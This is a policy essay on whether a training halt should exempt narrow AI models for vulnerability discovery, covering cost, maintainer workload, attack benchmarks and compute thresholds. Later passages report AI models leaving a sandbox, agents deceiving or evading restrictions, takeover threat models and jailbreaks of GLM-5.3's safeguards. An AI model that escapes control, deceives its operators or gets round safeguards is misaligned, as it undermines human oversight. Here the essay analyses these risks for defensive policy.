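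Other companies have had similar experiences. The internet company Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that other frontier models in the same harness found "a fair number" of the same bugs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that Forescout found four previously unknown flaws in OpenNDS, a widely used networking program, including one in code that Forescout's analysts had already checked by hand.

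A mixture of older models should also find more flaws than any one of them. The security company SRLabs ran four models on two codebases, and its paper *beyond fable* reports that each caught different kinds of vulnerability. Even a much smaller second model added to the total. That is encouraging for defenders during a halt, although a new frontier model would presumably find more flaws as well.

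Carlini and colleagues use the FFmpeg flaw to argue the opposite. Programmers turned a harmless mistake into a vulnerability when they reorganised the code in 2010, and every fuzzer and human reviewer missed it until Mythos Preview found it. Carlini and colleagues also point out that heavily audited software has almost no trivial flaws left. The remaining flaws are mostly ones that earlier tools couldn't find, so the share could be lowest in some of the most important programs.

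Results for cheaper models give this argument some support. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports that most tested models were right in roughly 70% to 90% of the cases they flagged. But GLM-5.3 and versions of Grok 4.6 found only 13% to 17% of the flaws, and DeepSeek V4 Flash found 6.7%. Semgrep tested one type of web flaw, and its results vary a lot between runs.

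The test setup can also change a model's result. In Semgrep's earlier test, no model gave a fully correct account of the OpenBSD flaw when it had to read the whole file. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that in a test by another company, Vidoc Security, Opus 4.6 reproduced that flaw in all three attempts and GPT-5.4 in none.

Curl doesn't fit Carlini and colleagues' position well, because it is among the most heavily audited programs and Mythos found only one vulnerability there in May. According to AISLE (2026), news of that result prompted others to do research that led to the highest number of published vulnerabilities in any curl release up to then. Firefox doesn't fit Fort's position well, because Mozilla fixed far more flaws once it had Mythos Preview, although its harness had also improved. The share probably varies widely between programs, and neither 70%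 nor 30% seems unreasonable.

### What a solved task costs

The narrow model apex-flash-1 solved nearly as many of its developer's test tasks as Claude Opus 5. The costs in the table come from Le Fil IA's *Un modèle ouvert peut-il faire de la recherche en sécurité ?* (2026), a summary that AI agents wrote and published without human review.

| Model | Tasks solved, of 60 | Cost of all 60 attempts | Cost per solved task |
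|---|---|---|---|
| apex-flash-1 | 40 | $2.38 | $0.06 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, its base model | 36 | $4.56 | $0.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 43 | $74.68 | $1.74 |

Opus 5 costs about 29 times as much per solved task as apex-flash-1. That figure comes from one run of each model on Cantina's own test, and the 60 tasks are less varied than they look because they are three versions each of 20 cases. apex-flash-1 needs about 640 gigabytes of chip memory at full precision, so a firm would need either a server with several AI chips or one of the compressed versions other people have made.

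The average cost leaves out the value of the extra solutions. Using Opus 5 instead of apex-flash-1 costs $72.30 more and solves three more tasks, which is about $24 per extra task. A bank would gladly pay that to find a serious flaw in its payment system.

A defender could buy 31 runs of apex-flash-1 for the price of one Opus 5 run. Extra attempts help, but not if the model misunderstands the code in the same way every time. Six of Hacktron's eight models missed the account-takeover flaw, and they might have missed it however many times they were run.

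A sensible defender would use both models. Opus 5 must have solved at least three tasks that apex-flash-1 failed, so running the cheap model on all 60 tasks and Opus 5 on the 20 failures would solve at least 43, for about $27 at Opus 5's average price. But nobody marks the flaws in real code in advance. When the cheap model finds nothing, the defender can't tell whether the code is safe or the model missed a flaw, and so doesn't know where to use the stronger model.

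A training halt would leave Opus 5 on sale. In this example, defenders would lose a successor that might have solved some of the 17 tasks Opus 5 failed.

Defenders don't always need a narrow model to save money. The Israeli company A Security asked general-purpose models to prove which suspected flaws in specially built web applications were real. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 per validated finding, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the commercial models, and found the most flaws per run. GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, cost $10.49. These figures exclude the cost of discovering the suspected flaws.

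### After discovery

Whoever finds a flaw has to report it to the maintainers, who confirm it, fix it and publish a new version. Users then have to install that version, and the thermometer's owner gets no protection until they do.

Curl has an unusually full public record of this work. It began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019, and *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) puts the total at over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. It stopped paying on 31 January 2026. Security.NL's *Curl ontving als gevolg van AI bijna alleen nog maar fake bugmeldingen* reports that more than 15% of submissions once described a real vulnerability, but fewer than 5% did in 2025. Many people were submitting AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. Stenberg also complained that reports without obvious AI nonsense had got worse, and that some people seemed keener to find fault than to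 help.

The end of curl's bounty is now poor evidence that AI reports are worthless. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, writes that false reports have practically disappeared since spring. AI had some part in all of the hundreds of reports that curl received in the months before October, and most were accurate. They often included a working demonstration of the problem, which used to take a lot of effort to produce.

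Curl's maintainers now have too many good reports. In 2025 one arrived every 50 hours on average, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*, and the interval then fell to about a day. Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter of 24 October 2026 that curl had been receiving about ten a day since the previous weekend. According to AISLE, the project had already temporarily stopped accepting vulnerability reports in July to relieve its security team.

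Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, says that each report takes hours or even days to assess, and that better reports take longer. Once the maintainers have confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick. If each report took four hours, ten reports a day would give one person 40 hours of work, a full week's worth, every day. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, assessing one report would cost $400, far more than the difference between $0.06 and $1.74 for the search.

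Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people can help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to use those flaws before users receive a fix. He also says that when curl publishes its fixes, many researchers immediately give them to AI models to look for omissions and similar mistakes, which produces more reports.

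Publishing the fixes is a lot of work too. Curl's release of 14 October fixed 24 vulnerabilities. Stenberg then prepared new versions of three older releases, which took 55 separate patches, according to his weekly letter of 16 October 2026.

Few figures exist on delays in fixing flaws. Of the 41 real problems in Anthropic's November reports, 11 remained unfixed after 13 days. By April, developers had patched a tiny share of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. That share is hard to interpret because Anthropic had been searching for only a few weeks, and some of the delay came from having people check its reports before sending them. For the Brotli flaw, a fix already existed but its release was delayed.

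The Linux kernel, Firefox and Python are among the projects that have told Stenberg they see the same trend as curl. Some software may soon have nobody to fix it. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library, will stop work on it in April 2027, and Stenberg doubts that a new team will simply appear by then.

### When fixing is the limit

Suppose maintainers can fix at most 600 of the 1,000 flaws in the earlier illustration. With new frontier models, defenders would find all 1,000 and fix 600. If the tools still available under a halt found 700, defenders would still fix 600, so the halt would not reduce the number of fixes. If those tools found only 300, defenders would fix all 300, which is 300 fewer than with the new models.

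| Share the remaining tools reach | Loss if maintainers can fix every flaw | Loss if they can fix 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 0 |
| 30% | 700 | 300 |

The estimate of zero is too optimistic because it treats all flaws as equally dangerous. A better model might help maintainers choose the worst 600. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs, which would normally sit in a backlog, into one serious exploit. Other frontier models often described an interesting bug well and then stopped. Fort argues that defenders need complete exploits much less often than they need to find, sort and patch bugs reliably. He is probably right about organisations that can fix everything they find. For an overloaded project, evidence that a particular bug is dangerous could be more useful than another hundred bug reports.

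New models might also raise the limit of 600 by doing more of the repair work, where current models have plenty of room to improve. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to patch six complex, high-impact flaws. The models rarely closed every known route to the flaw without also changing how the program behaved, though they may do better on simpler flaws. Stenberg says some of OSS-Scanner's patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix.

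Because curl's maintainers spend most of their time on assessment, better judgement would probably help them more than better patches. Stenberg finds that AI models, like the people who submit reports, are still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. If the next frontier models were much better at this, losing them could hurt curl more than any missed discovery.

Maintainers could also fix more flaws without new models if they had more money and staff. Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that he mainly needs paying customers, so he can pay people to work on curl. Large organisations like Mozilla would lose most from missed discoveries because they already have the staff to fix what they find. Small projects would lose less, but a halt wouldn't reduce their workload much, because the models producing the large number of reports they now receive would keep running.

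Finding flaws helps even an overloaded project if it happens before new code reaches users. Fort says AISLE's analyser already checks proposed changes to curl and OpenSSL. If it catches a missing length check then, the programmer corrects the change and nobody has to publish a warning or install an update. Cheap narrow models like Antares suit this job well.

### Free, subject to approval or banned

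The example so far assumes that developers can train narrow models during the halt. Suppose that 100 of the 700 flaws within reach at 70% could be found only with narrow models trained after the halt began. If we ignore the limit on fixing, a ban on that training would raise the loss from 300 flaws to 400.

| Rule for new narrow training | What defenders could still do | Loss in the illustration |
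|---|---|---|
| Free | Train models for new languages, new types of flaw and their own code | 300 |
| Needs approval | The same, but later and only if the regulator agrees | Between 300 and 400 |
| Banned | Use finished models, fuzzers and static analysers | 400 |

The evidence on how much new narrow training adds is mixed. In Cantina's test, tuning added only four solved tasks, but it also halved the cost. Defenders would lose little from a ban on such work, at least at first. But Cisco's Antares models could barely do their task before training, and afterward the largest practically tied with GPT-5.5. Defenders would lose most where they want a model small enough to run constantly on one chip.

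A ban would also make defenders more dependent on the big laboratories. Pedhapati and colleagues warn that a security company can lose access to a commercial model because of export controls, or find that hidden safeguards have made it worse at security work. An open-weight model offers some protection against this. Defenders could still run one under a ban, but they couldn't adapt it.

Defenders would lose less under an approval requirement than under a ban if the regulator acted quickly. Delays would matter most when a new type of flaw appeared and defenders wanted a model to search for it at once. Small firms might not apply if approval required inspections. A regulator could reduce the loss by not requiring a long review for models that only rank files or draft patches.

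If training narrow models stayed legal, a developer could also help with curl's main bottleneck, which is separating vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. Curl now publishes its minor reports with the maintainers' verdicts, and a developer could use them to train a small model to do this sorting. If training narrow models were banned, maintainers would have to keep sorting reports themselves or rely on existing models.

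## Would the halt still reduce the risk of AI cyberattacks?

Attackers could also use almost every tool that a halt left available to defenders. A fuzzer that exposes the thermometer's missing length check is as useful to a thief as to the manufacturer, and so is a small model that identifies which file to read.

Whether continued training of narrow models would defeat the halt depends on what governments want from it. They might want to prevent models that run long attacks on their own, slow the spread of vulnerability discovery, or prevent general systems that escape human control. Such training would undermine some of these aims much more than others.

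### Long attacks without human help

A halt would already be late for reducing the risk of AI cyberattacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI had spent five months building the network and sees no evidence that progress in cyber capabilities will slow down.

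The models started with a network connection but no login, and had to obtain the password hash of the research network's administrator. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median run of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. But nobody was defending the network, one of Windows' main protections was off, and a mistake in a router's settings gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks unaided, but it doesn't take the result as proof that AI can reliably break into well-protected organisations.

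A training halt would leave both Astra models in service, so its benefit would come from preventing their successors. That benefit could be large, because performance on this range went from constant failure with Sol to constant success with Astra. Small narrow models would hardly reduce the benefit, since nobody has shown that Antares or VulnLLM-R could get through even the first steps of a network attack.

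Security training for large open-weight models is a more serious problem. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Astra completed nine of ten in a separate test with somewhat different tasks. GLM-5.3 is still well behind, but eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that it uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released two months earlier. Z.ai therefore improved on GLM-5.2 without new pre-training.

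The improvement in building exploits was large. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, gives Anthropic's results on the Chrome benchmark that Kimi K3 had attempted in July. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Kimi K3 had built none, although the British and American testers may have set up the benchmark differently. Anthropic sells a competing product and has an interest in making open-weight models look dangerous. It also has an interest in making Mythos look far ahead, but these figures show the two models were close.

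MIRI's draft might well allow this kind of training. Suppose a developer trains an existing model with 40 billion active parameters to build exploits, and each attempt takes 200,000 tokens. At about ten operations per parameter per token, the developer could run 125,000 attempts before reaching 10²² FLOP and needing approval. The ban on post-training would begin at 1.25 million attempts.

### The spread of vulnerability discovery

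Reducing the risk of AI cyberattacks is the aim a halt would serve least, because most of the tools are already public. AISI points out that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can never withdraw the model or monitor its use. Users can also remove the safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests.

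An attacker may not need to discover a new flaw. Programmers often publish a fix's code before users receive the update, and the fix shows where the flaw is. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Each exploit would need only one click from the victim. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash built an exploit from a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40.

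Existing models have already been trained, so a halt wouldn't affect them. New narrow models would make it even easier to search for vulnerabilities. A criminal group could tune one to look for missing length checks in thousands of cheap household devices. But the group could already do much of that with a fuzzer and an existing open-weight model, so the extra harm from the new training would probably be modest.

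Narrow models could also help attackers indirectly. If they help defenders find and fix more flaws, attackers will have more published fixes to study for clues to the flaws they repair. This is a much bigger problem for a thermometer that has never been updated than for a browser that updates itself overnight. The NCSC now advises organisations to install security fixes within hours rather than days, and that advice would still apply during a halt.

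A halt could still slow the spread of better tools for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had similar models. If no laboratory trained a stronger model, defenders could use that head start without facing another jump in capability partway through.

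### Systems that escape human control

MIRI's draft is mainly about preventing a general AI system from permanently taking power from people. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the large cyberattacks that people might carry out with AI, but might not survive such a takeover. They regard a halt as the only acceptable protection against a takeover.

Small narrow models barely weaken this protection. To take power, a system would need to plan over long periods, deceive people and respond to events it hadn't been trained for. Training a model to name the file that contains a flaw teaches it very little of this. An escaped system could use a narrow model as a tool, but a system capable of escaping would probably be good at finding flaws anyway.

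Training a large general model in security is riskier, because a model that has learned to get past access controls might use that skill against its developer. OpenAI's models left their sandbox during a test in July. As far as anyone knows, open-weight models haven't yet done anything so serious. According to The Straits Times, Reuters identified at least 20 studies documenting deception, hidden failures or attempts to get around restrictions by agents using Chinese models, but found no evidence that any agent had independently escaped its operator's control. Relying on that record would be unwise, because operators of downloaded models have no duty to report escapes.

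Research on narrow models could also matter more than the models themselves if it produced a cheaper way to train general systems. MIRI's limits on research would need to cover such research.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July 2026 AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI calculated each gap by comparing a model's release date with that of the closed model whose results were most similar. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on the 70 short tasks, where it matched Opus 4.6, and by almost seven months on the simulated networks. CAISI, the American institute, also judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

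The estimate covers only two open-weight models, and only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level. It compares those two with closed models that predate the larger gains made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that it couldn't predict whether open-weight models would match those gains, but GLM-5.3 has since matched at least part of them.

| Estimate | Open-weight models | Months behind on cyber tasks |
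|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 |
| US standards institute (NIST), September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |
| NCSC, December 2026 | Open-weight releases in general | 4–6 |

The October figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The NCSC based its range on AISI's work, so that range isn't independent evidence. The choice of tests can also change the estimated gap by several months. *How far behind are open models?* compares general abilities on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

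How much a halt would reduce the risk depends on which developers it covers. If only the leading American companies stopped, developers of open-weight models would keep training and could reach the same level within months. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The NCSC expects open-weight models comparable to Astra during 2027, and a halt limited to OpenAI and Anthropic would do little to change that.

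If the halt covered everyone's large training runs, developers would have to close the gap by post-training the base models they already had. GLM-5.3 shows they could close some of it this way, but nobody knows whether post-training could bring its base model to Astra's level. UK AISI and CAISI found a wide gap on long attacks even for Kimi K3, which has nearly four times as many parameters as GLM-5.3.

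### Falling compute needs

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed threshold becomes looser every year. If the compute needed falls by a factor r each year, the time it takes to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP is

t = log(10²⁴ ÷ 10²²) ÷ log r = log 100 ÷ log r.

At threefold a year, this gives about 4.2 years. At sixfold, it gives about 2.6.

| Compute needed today (FLOP) | Years to reach 10²² at threefold a year | Years to reach 10²² at sixfold a year |
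|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 10²⁶ | 8.4 | 5.1 |

MIRI cites the published estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. It sees a faster trend in recent data but gives no number for it, so the sixfold column is only an illustration. The decline would also begin before the halt, since MIRI imagined its agreement taking effect one or two years after it wrote the draft. By then, at threefold a year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be as capable as one that needed between 3 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the time of the draft. The training compute of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b falls within that range.

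The table applies to models trained from scratch. A developer who starts from an existing base model doesn't have to wait, because MIRI's draft doesn't count the compute already used to train it. For security work, that exemption is probably a bigger weakness in the halt than the falling cost of pre-training.

The trend may not hold for cyber skills. The threefold figure comes from measurements of how well models predict ordinary text, which is a very different task from breaking into a network. Progress has been much faster on some narrow tasks. For example, Antares-3B matched GPT-5.5 at locating a known type of flaw after very little specialised training. Progress could be slower on long attacks, where a model must keep recovering from its own mistakes for hours and developers have few good records to train it on.

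A halt would itself change the trend. Developers found many of the past efficiency gains through open research and large experiments, and MIRI's draft would restrict both. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year, but that depended on a constant supply of new models. Without new frontier models, small models would have no better models to catch up with once they matched the existing ones.

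Freezing base and teacher models should also slow progress, though by an uncertain amount. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on exploits than on other tasks. If copying a teacher's answers is a poor way to learn exploit-building, old teacher models would help only a little. But a model that sometimes builds working exploits can improve through reinforcement learning without a better teacher, because a program can check whether each exploit works. The freeze would therefore probably slow progress in general planning more than in exploit-building.

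### A leak or a tolerable gap?

A critic could argue that leaving these models uncovered defeats the halt's purpose. Governments would have stopped training because AI was becoming too good at attacking computers, but would still let people train AI to do that. The problem would also grow as developers learned to do more with the permitted compute.

This argument is weak for small models that find flaws. They add only a little to what attackers can already do with GLM-5.3, which attackers would still have if those models were stopped. The argument is much stronger for large open-weight models with new security training. GLM-5.3 became far better at exploits without a new base model, and a halt that let everyone make similar improvements every few months would miss one of the main developments it was meant to stop.

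Supporters of a halt could reply that the gap is tolerable because the greatest dangers still require enormous training runs. The Berkeley professors argue in Mint that small runs may escape detection, but that going significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. During that time, the owner would have to keep convincing the world that the chips were doing something else. The professors also think countries would have reason to keep the agreement, since a country caught cheating would lose the benefits of everyone else's restraint.

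Leaving small runs alone would also keep defensive work going. A ban on them would mostly stop the companies that obey it, while a criminal with a few chips could ignore it and probably never be caught. Such a ban could also reduce political support for the halt. The United States withdrew its 2015 proposal on intrusion software after security researchers and companies objected, even though it would only have required export licences.

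I give this argument less weight because some permitted runs could have significant effects. Two servers with eight H100s each, the most that MIRI's draft allows outside declared facilities, could do 10²² FLOP of training in about 18 days and 10²³ in six months, at the speed assumed earlier. MIRI concedes that a group of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably. The largest open-weight models would be awkward to train on so few chips, but a model the size of GLM-5.3 Flash would be more manageable if the developer trained only a small set of added parameters. Someone could therefore do a substantial amount of exploit training in secret.

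The professors also concede that cheating could become easier to hide as training gets more efficient. The gap is easiest to tolerate in the first few years, and when the aim is to prevent uncontrolled general systems. Even without the gap, the halt would have been weak protection against ordinary criminals.

### Lowering the thresholds

Governments could try to close the gap by lowering the compute thresholds, but they would have to lower them very far. The table shows how long one server with eight H100s would take to reach each level, at the same speed as before.

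| Threshold (FLOP) | Time on one server | Would it cover Foundation-Sec-8B's training? | Would it cover FineSec's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 36 days | No | No |
| 10²¹ | 3.6 days | No | No |
| 10²⁰ | 9 hours | Yes | No |
| 8 × 10¹⁷ | 4 minutes | Yes | Just |

The four-minute run would cost about $2 in rent. A rule that covered it would also cover a student's homework, a hospital's model for reading scans and a shop's model for predicting sales. MIRI set its monitoring threshold high enough to avoid accidentally catching hobbyists and ordinary users, and acknowledges that setting thresholds too low would waste a great deal of AI's value. It also points out that inspectors would notice a run on 100,000 chips much more easily than one on 1,000. A run on eight chips would be even harder to notice.

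Suppose a lower threshold brought in 10,000 more training runs a year, 100 of them for security work. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors would each visit every run that needs approval, adding 20,000 visits. Only 200 would be to security projects, many of them defensive. The inspectors would also have less time for the few very large runs where a mistake could be disastrous.

Governments could do less damage with a narrower change that leaves small base models alone and sets a stricter post-training limit for models whose base took more than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That would cover further exploit training of models like GLM-5.3 but exempt Foundation-Sec-8B and VulnLLM-R. It would still restrict harmless projects, such as tuning a large model to translate legal documents, and inspectors would still struggle to find anyone who trained one in secret.
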